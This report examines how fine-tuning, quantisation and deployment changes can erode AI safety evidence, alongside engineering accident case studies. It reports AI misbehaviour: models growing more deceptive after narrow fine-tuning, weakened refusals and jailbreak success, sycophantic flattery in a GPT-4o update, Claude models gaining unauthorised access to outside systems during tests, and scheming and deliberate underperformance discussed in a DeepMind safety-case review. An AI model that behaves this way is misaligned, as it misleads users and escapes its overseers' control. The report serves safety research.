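If a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the shift is 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points of capability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost skill. Models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers hardly shifted, so the harmful answers caused most of the effect.

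Domingues and colleagues also put the eight original questions to each model. On average, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers, but their discrimination score shifted by 0.18. Training on one set of bad mathematics answers also produced a score of zero on the eight questions, but it shifted the deception score by 0.31. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A short test after fine-tuning can therefore miss a large change in a behaviour it doesn't cover.

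Good results before fine-tuning provide little protection against misalignment afterward. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one given extra examples of well-behaved AI. That model behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after each of three narrow fine-tunings.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A team might hope to limit the effects of training by inspecting the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which this fails. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the design:

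1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency towards misalignment.
2. The teacher generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.
3. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining data, and a second student on data from a model without the trait.
5. They ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

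The first student often picked up the trait, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. They found it when teacher and student started from the same base model, and their mathematical analysis helps to explain why. In a simplified version, *Δ* is the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and *J* describes how the model's outputs change with its weights. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the untrained student's by about *JΔ*. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by:

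step = *η* · *J*ᵀ*JΔ*

Here *η* is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply the step by *Δ*:

*Δ* · step = *η* · |*JΔ*|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, whatever the data are about. The argument fails if the two models start with different weights, because *JΔ* no longer describes the difference between their outputs.

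*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later complicated this account with thousands of trials on small models. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training data, the figure was 19%, and the typical increase was less than one percentage point. A shared base model therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary.

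Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then answered unrelated questions. A student model from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers but remained far behind the teacher. A student from a different base model did not improve.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained, although Tang and colleagues found it in one small model trained that way. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves in 98% of its answers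 when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 1% when the test used a different one.

This fragility makes the effect less likely in practice but also easier to miss, since a team that tested the student with the second prompt would have found nothing. An engineer will not find the trait by reading every line of the number lists, so the data record for a language model should name the model that generated each data set as well as describe the contents.

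### Smaller copies and light fine-tuning

Developers often release a compressed copy of the model they tested. One compression method, quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a few values (16 in a 4-bit copy). Valot and colleagues worked with networks that have numerical outputs, so they could reserve part of the permitted error for quantisation. A chatbot's refusals are harder to handle this way, because a slight change in one early word can lead to a completely different answer.

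In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small models with their compressed copies on the same prompts. One test gave the model a harmful request and the first few words of a compliant reply, then measured how often the model continued the reply. Another used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. The table includes the two clear shifts Kaya found and results from two other studies. One of these studies is on medical requests, and the other is on compressing the cache, which stores a model's intermediate results during a conversation.

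| Change | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Continues a harmful reply | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| 4-bit weights | Llama-3.2-3B | Complies with jailbreak prompts | 45.0% | 34.8% |
| 4-bit weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Refuses unsafe medical requests | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| 4-bit cache | Mistral-7B | Refuses harmful requests | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| 2-bit cache | Gemma-2-9B | Refuses harmful requests | 72.8% | 13.4% |

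The medical result comes from *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026). Of the five models tested, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best, so a team that checked only accuracy would have had no warning that the model was refusing less. The cache results come from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026). Mistral's refusal rate fell by only about two points, but the model complied with 20% of the requests it had previously refused and began refusing others. Compressing the cache doesn't change the weights, so a record of the weights file would show no difference.

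Averages over several models can also hide changes in individual models. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit copies refused 19.1% of harmless requests on average, compared with 18.6% for the originals. But the refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one model and fell by 15.2 in another.

Kaya tested whether the size of the rounding error could predict its effect. Random errors of the same size moved the models in both directions, with an average shift close to zero, while doubling or halving the real error changed the shift roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depended on the exact pattern of rounding. Another common 4-bit format shifted neither model. Kaya concludes that developers have to compare each compressed copy with its original.

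Light fine-tuning can do more damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers trained models on 100 harmless examples. Attacks then succeeded more than 52% of the time, even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on school mathematics weakened a Llama model's safeguards. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmful outputs could return after harmless fine-tuning while output quality stayed the same or improved.

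### Which claims to recheck

After any of these changes, impact analysis should begin by marking every claim about the learned component's behaviour. The team can remove a claim from the list only if it can show that the change doesn't affect it. Claims about other things can often stay. Suppose the pedestrian-brake team corrects 200 wrong labels and retrains the detector:

| Claim | What to do | Reason |
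|---|---|---|
| A range of 80 metres is enough at 70 km/h | Keep | It rests on arithmetic |
| Every training image is 752 by 480 pixels | Keep | Only the labels have changed |
| The code rejects pedestrians in mid-air | Keep | Nobody has changed the rule or its code |
| The detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | Test again | The weights are new |
| The network in the car matches the trained one | Compare again | The team has to convert the new weights |
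| The car brakes correctly in its operating domain | Test again | It depends on the detector |

A team can show that an update hasn't changed a behaviour if the old and new versions of the network carry out exactly the same calculations, because their outputs will then match. If there are few enough possible inputs, the team can instead test them all, as Christensen and colleagues did for their collision-avoidance tables. Otherwise the evidence is statistical. The team can run the new detector on cases that the old one got right, and use the calculation for failure-free trials to put an upper limit on the share of such cases that the update breaks.

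Running both versions on the same cases also helps separate a real shift from noise. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the original and 4-bit versions of Llama gave different results for 67 of the 400 prompts. The original alone complied with 54 of these, and the 4-bit copy alone with 13. If the differences were random, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests. In Kaya's other test, the 8-bit copies changed the result for up to 10% of prompts, but the changes roughly cancelled out, so one changed answer is weak evidence of a shift.

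Testing every behavioural claim is practical for a pedestrian detector, which has a short list of requirements. Nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose chatbot, so its developer can test many behaviours but cannot prove that nothing else has changed.

### Changes with small or predictable effects

Not every change to a model disturbs all of its behaviour. Ten of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models showed no consistent emergent misalignment, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed under any of Domingues and colleagues' 13 data sets. The Qwen3.8-27B result may not carry over to other training methods, since Domingues and colleagues suspect that their version of LoRA covered too little of that model's unusual architecture.

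Some methods limit the side effects of retraining and fine-tuning. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) mixed the weights of the old and new models, which cut negative flips by up to a factor of three and kept the improvement in accuracy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping beforehand would have kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

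Stopping training early may hide some of the problem instead of removing it. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one model whose training had been stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three other remedies reduced misalignment, but it still reappeared in particular contexts.

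In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that some effects of fine-tuning are predictable. They used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. A tool like this could help a team decide what to test first, but it doesn't yet justify skipping tests, because predictions that are right on average can still be wrong about the one behaviour that matters. Model size is an unreliable guide too, because Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship.

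### Approving planned changes in advance

Regulators can't demand a completely new approval after every update without discouraging useful improvements. The FDA's answer for medical devices is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for approval. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

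- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

Suppose an AI tool looks for strokes in images from two makes of scanner, and its manufacturer plans to retrain it for a third. The plan could specify the new data and require the tool to find at least 90% of strokes on each of the three makes. If the FDA accepts the plan and the retrained tool passes, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. Retesting on the original two makes is essential because retraining for the third could make the tool worse on them.

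The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The final version covers AI in general, not only machine learning (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). The FDA issued the current version on 18 August 2025. It applies to all three main routes to market, but Knobbe Martens, a law firm, points out that FDA guidance isn't legally binding. The current version also explains when a change still requires a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

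Under a plan of this kind, the manufacturer commits to tests before it knows the results, so it doesn't have to predict every effect of retraining. This approach suits devices with a narrow purpose, for which a fixed set of tests can cover most of what matters. The tests can still miss a dependency that nobody thought of when writing the plan.

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance are not substantial modifications.

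It is hard to know whether an unplanned change affects compliance. The experiments on refusals suggest that a provider would have to test its system to find out, even after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, which it might regard as a minor change. DO-330, the aviation standard for tools, is clearer on this because it requires the applicant to show that an earlier approval still holds.

### Reusing an earlier model's evidence

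The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies rely on a previous model's assessment. Signing the code is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only companies with the most advanced models, which the European Commission describes as small in number. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions. One is that the company needs a "safe reference model". To qualify, a model must have come out before the chapter was published, or have completed a full risk assessment with acceptable results. The company must also know enough about that model's design, behaviour and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

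A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if:

- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause that harm
- its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless increases
- no known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one

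The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company doesn't have to update its safety report every six months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company may not have to publish a summary of the report either.

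The benchmark condition is sensible for dangerous skills, since a model with less knowledge of weapons is less useful to someone building one, but it is a poor test of whether safeguards still work. A compressed copy with weaker refusals could score slightly lower than its original on every capability benchmark and still be more dangerous. The third condition covers differences in behaviour and safeguards, so it should exclude that copy from the exemption, but only if the company knows about the difference or has reason to expect it. Published experiments on quantisation and fine-tuning arguably give every company such a reason, so a careful company would compare refusals directly before relying on the exemption.

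The code is stricter when a company has reason to think a change has seriously undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues list further training and access to new tools as changes that could do this. If the company made the change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update its report before release. It can reuse the parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, but it must work out for itself which parts those are.

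## Accidents and incidents in which a dependency was missed

Engineers on the European rocket Ariane 5 also had to decide how much evidence from an earlier system they could reuse. The navigation unit had flown on the previous rocket, Ariane 4, and they assumed it would work on the new one. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the first Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded.

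### Ariane 5's reused navigation software

Ariane 5's inertial reference unit measured the rocket's orientation and movement, and the main computer used these measurements to steer the engine nozzles. Part of the unit's software aligned it on the launch pad. According to the official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), this part served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, keeping it running let the launch team restart a countdown after a late interruption without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

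The alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The unit treated this as a fault and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

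The project had relied on the claim that this number would stay within its limit. Engineers had looked for operations that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal speed, that was true on Ariane 4's trajectory but not on Ariane 5's. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

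Lions otherwise praises the project's records for their completeness and traceability. Someone tracing the alignment function backward would have found a real requirement for it, but one that applied only to Ariane 4. The source code did not directly refer to the reason for leaving three variables unprotected, and the volume of documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers.

No rule seems to have required the link between the trajectory and the limit. Lions argues that a statement of operating limits "should be mandatory" for such equipment, which implies that it wasn't. Aviation's conditions for using service history would have raised the question, because they include the relevance of the old environment to the new one. Furniss reported in Flight International that the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. By the calculation for failure-free trials, 57 successes support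 only a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%, and only for launches like Ariane 4's.

Structural coverage would probably not have helped, because the conversion ran during every Ariane 4 countdown and a coverage tool would have marked it as covered. Impact analysis could have found the problem if someone had recorded that the converted value depended on the trajectory.

A realistic test could have found it without that record. Lions concluded that the failure would have appeared if the supplier had mounted the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight. The project had also planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The simulations therefore relied on that claim instead of testing it. After the accident, investigators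 ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

### A safety case with unfinished hazards

The dependency that destroyed Ariane 5 was hard to see in the documents, but the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, listed the fatal hazard and marked the work on it as unfinished.

On 2 September 2006, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, republished by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

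The danger had built up through three design changes. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, its successor connected a conditioning pack in about 1979, and a permanent air-to-air refuelling system followed in about 1989. An engineer assessing the refuelling system needed to know where overflowing fuel could go and what was hot there. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) put the pipes at 400 degrees and noted that the safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in that part of the aircraft.

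BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups, so adding the two percentages would overstate the share left unfinished.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

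In this case, regulations introduced in September 2002 did require the missing work. They made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft so that developers would identify, assess and mitigate potentially catastrophic hazards. Counting the hazards with a finished assessment would have exposed the problem quickly, though code coverage is irrelevant to a fuel leak. Impact analysis in 1989 could also have helped if it had traced the fuel from the new refuelling system to the duct.

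The project team also had a specific reason to doubt that H73 was under control, because the duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. Haddon-Cave concluded that the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. This was an informal service-history argument, without the conditions that make one credible. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, pointed out that the aircraft were ageing and that the RAF had used them much more heavily since the late 1990s. The people who flew and maintained them could have described these changes, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

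Haddon-Cave's conclusions count against simply recording more links. He thought military safety cases were already too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were audited for process rather than substance. He recommended shorter "risk cases", written in-house with help from operators. Lions had made a similar point about audits in 1996, recommending that reviewers consider the substance of arguments instead of confirming that the checks had been done.

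The British military's current manual for air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, tells the owner of a safety case to state the types of operation and the environments the case covers. If the aircraft is later used in a new way, it is easier to see that the old argument doesn't apply. This would have helped with Ariane 5, whose trajectory was outside the conditions in which the old unit had been used. It would have helped less with XV230, which was refuelling in the air as the RAF intended.

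### A flight-control function that became more powerful

Boeing's 737 MAX is a newer version of an airliner that regulators first certified in 1967. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Investigators suspected MCAS, a software function that could push the nose down automatically. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that they thought MCAS had responded to one faulty sensor, which wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall.

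Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then modified it to work at low speeds as well. This change made a relatively benign function much more aggressive, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review team, which included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that two central safety documents had not been consistently updated as the design changed. These were the functional hazard assessment, which sets out what could happen if a function fails, and the system safety assessment, which examines whether the design deals with those failures adequately.

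The claim that MCAS was safe therefore rested partly on stale evidence. It also rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would act immediately if the controls became heavy, for example by adjusting the trim. The crews in the two accidents did not respond this way. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully know about the function. The removal should have prompted someone to ask whether pilots would still recognise a malfunction.

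When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA's Changed Product Rule requires it to assess the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect. The sensors that measure the 737 MAX's angle to the airflow were the same as on the previous 737, and no change affected them, so they fell outside the assessment even though MCAS depended on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule.

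This exposes a weakness in the basic procedure for impact analysis. The relevant part of the map has one arrow:

angle sensor → MCAS

An engineer who starts from the changed item, MCAS, and traces only what it affects will never reach the sensor, even if the map is complete. The engineer also has to trace backward from MCAS and check whether its inputs are reliable enough for what it can now do. The review's members recommended this by extending the rule to "areas affecting a change". When the FAA (2021) later examined the aircraft's return to service, it listed the use of a single angle sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's ability to issue its command repeatedly as the second.

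The link from MCAS to its own hazard assessment is much more ordinary, and a forward analysis should have found it. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems. Members of the review called for closely connecting safety analysis with development, and cited those guidelines as an example of good practice. The review did not say that Boeing had violated the guidelines, only that its processes could meet the objectives more robustly.

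Code coverage would probably not have revealed the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review identifies errors in requirements and design as the main risk with functions like MCAS, which fits Rushby's finding about earlier incidents. If the requirements make the software rely on one sensor, correct code will act on that sensor's readings even when they are faulty. Simulator tests with pilots might have shown how crews would respond, but nobody designed such tests for MCAS because nobody had marked it as needing extra attention to human factors.

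The review used preliminary information about the accidents, and its recommendations are a collection of members' views that did not need everyone's agreement. Its evidence about the certification documents is stronger because the team spent two weeks examining Boeing's records.

### A chatbot update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

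OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about. The company often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a training reward for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

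A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a candid one, and each of three changes favours flattery by 0.2 points:

| Changes in the model | Flattering answer's score relative to the candid one |
|---|---|
| None | −0.5 |
| Any one | −0.3 |
| Any two | −0.1 |
| All three | +0.1 |

A team that tested the changes one at a time, or even in pairs, would find that training still favoured candid answers. Only the full combination would reverse that preference. This illustrates Sculley and colleagues' principle that changing anything changes everything. Testing the combined model is the only direct way to check for such an effect.

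OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its release evaluations measured sycophancy. It also ran a comparison in which a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. The comparison used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update on the same kind of rating. If users tend to reward flattery, the training and the comparison would both favour it, so the comparison was not independent evidence that the model behaved well.

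Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In a safety case, the testers' comments would have been a defeater, and the company would have needed a reason to dismiss them. The favourable ratings were a poor reason because they didn't measure what worried the testers.

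OpenAI cites no outside rule in its account, but its own Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Requirements coverage could therefore have found the gap, because tracing each line of the Model Spec forward to a release test would have shown that this requirement had no test.

Afterward, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. The new tests will catch sycophancy if it returns, but the next unwanted behaviour could be one that neither the Model Spec nor the tests cover.

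OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part". It did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so the evidence that the update was sycophantic is much stronger than the evidence about which changes caused the sycophancy.

### Faults in the software that runs a model

A model's answers can also get worse when nobody has retrained it. In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received poorer answers than usual. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes this to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

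One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

The third came from an attempted repair. Anthropic had earlier added a workaround because some servers occasionally dropped the most likely next word. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed users to a different bug that the workaround had been hiding, in the compiler that prepares the code for the chips. Nobody knew that correct answers also depended on the workaround in this way, so even a careful impact analysis based on the engineers' records would have missed the dependency.

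Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. The company had relied on the claim that its test results reflected the answers users were getting. That claim depends on the servers, routing and compiler as well as the model's weights.

Anthropic's explanation, like OpenAI's, does not mention any outside rule. Code coverage would not have detected a small drop in quality. A better check is to send the same questions through every type of server, both before and after release, and compare the results. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

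### Limits of case reports

All these cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often a missed dependency causes harm. Ariane 4 flew dozens of times with the same unprotected conversion without prompting an inquiry. If Ariane 5 had gained speed more slowly, the missed dependency might still be unknown.

It is also unsurprising that investigators found gaps in every case. Rempel's audits found them in nearly every project, including projects with no known accident. Suppose 95% of all projects have a gap somewhere, whether or not they fail. The chance that five projects picked at random would all have one is:

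0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

All five failures would therefore probably involve a gap even if gaps had nothing to do with failure. The case reports are more convincing than this count because they explain how a particular gap led to a particular failure. The explanation is strongest for Ariane 5, where investigators recovered both units, read their memory and reproduced the fault.

Calculating a failure rate would require counting the dependencies that people missed without harm and those they caught in time. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) mentions thousands of corrections during the programme's tests and reviews, but not how many concerned dependencies of this kind. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. That rate measures the whole aviation system, including its pilots and maintenance,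 so it is little help in judging the effect of the system's trace records.

Hindsight makes the gaps look more obvious than they were. An investigator can trace the explosion back to one variable, but the engineers had to search through thousands of possible problems before anything had gone wrong. Lions accepts that errors of this type are not easy to detect. Haddon-Cave is more definite and concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. That is plausible because H73 was already on the list, but someone would still have had to classify it correctly and then pay for a repair.

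The two AI reports come from companies that investigated themselves and chose what to publish, so outsiders can't check whether other changes contributed or whether similar problems went unreported.

A fairer test of impact analysis would give engineers the pre-launch documents from several projects without telling them which projects had failed. If the engineers flagged the link between Ariane 5's trajectory and its navigation software, that would be good evidence for the method. But if they also flagged 500 harmless links, a real project team might still have dismissed the warning.

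## Published safety cases for frontier AI and their reviews

Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now publish their safety arguments while the models are in use, so outsiders can look for missing dependencies before anything goes wrong. The public learned of the arguments behind Ariane 5 and the Nimrod only after the accidents.

### An argument that a model cannot scheme

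In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The case is an inability argument. It is meant to show that the model could not cause harm by scheming even if it tried, so the developer doesn't have to prove that the model has no such aims.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the case and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). As they describe it, Google DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what it is and what setting it is in. The company then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them,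 because of its results on proxy tasks that stand in for real sabotage. The argument has these links:

- results on stealth tasks → the model lacks the necessary stealth
- results on awareness tasks → the model lacks the necessary awareness
- either inability → the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming
- no severe harm from scheming → Google can use the model internally

The reviewers found the case unusually explicit about its structure, which made it easier to criticise. They object mainly to the third link, where Google DeepMind reasons that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. But in July 2024, a single faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which runs with privileged access, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone,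 with no stealth involved.

The reviewers' other example is weaker because it falls short of their own threshold for "severe harm". Google DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 when a software error sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

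The disputed premise is about what people can do under ordinary oversight, so both accidents are relevant to it, even if a defender replies that the safety case concerns only deliberate scheming. If a careless employee can cause that much damage, a malicious one presumably can too.

The fourth link may not exist, because the reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

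### What the argument depends on

The table lists seven dependencies of the Gemini case. "Recorded" means the dependency appears in the published documents. "Assumed" means the argument relies on the dependency holding but includes little evidence that it does. "Unknown" means an outsider cannot tell what the claim covers, although Google may know. The last column gives a suggested response, chosen from the four options for a gap under certification rules: close it, justify it, contain it or refuse the claim.

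| Dependency | Status | Reason | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Recorded for Gemini 2.5 Pro, assumed for later models | Google assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will also stay below the danger level | Close: test each new version |
| Prompting effort | Assumed | Google published the tests, but better prompts might raise the scores | Justify: have a separate team try to raise them, and leave a margin |
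| Tools | Unknown | "AI model" may or may not include tools, long-term memory and supporting software | Close: list the tools and repeat the tests with them |
| Safeguards | Unknown | The claim may or may not rely on guardrails around the model | Close: say which ones it relies on, and test them |
| Serving software | Unknown | There is no published description of the complete system | Close: run the tests on the servers that staff use |
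| Monitoring | Assumed | The argument compares oversight of the model with oversight of employees but gives few details | Contain: require approval for high-risk actions |
| Users | Unknown | "Internal deployment" could mean one research team or about 185,000 employees | Refuse the company-wide claim until Google defines the users |

A developer can reject a safety claim without banning the model. Google, for example, could approve the model for 50 researchers who have no access to Search or Android, and make a separate safety argument for other users.

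The record of a dependency can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A table of test conditions would have listed "no internet", and only a check of the actual connections would have exposed the error.

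Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models and their developers. Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can therefore reveal a gap before the review begins.

The Gemini case also depends on time. Developers are actively working to improve the abilities reported as missing in the case, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful. The reviewers recommend that such a case include a description of the behaviour that would make it invalid.

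### How twelve small doubts add up

The stealth branch of the argument needs all seven dependencies in the table to hold. It also needs five other things to be true:

- the testers scored the answers correctly
- the proxy tasks resemble real sabotage
- the model did not deliberately do badly
- the pass mark is in the right place
- severe harm really does require great stealth

Suppose each of these twelve links has a 2% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails depends on how the failures overlap. If no two links ever fail together, the chances simply add up:

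12 × 2% = 24%

This is the worst case. If the links fail independently, the chance is slightly lower:

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%

If the links always fail together, the total doubt is only 2%. A team would need to reduce the doubt about each link to about 0.4% to keep the total below 5% however the failures overlap.

These figures give the chance that the argument fails, which is different from the chance of a disaster because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is wrong.

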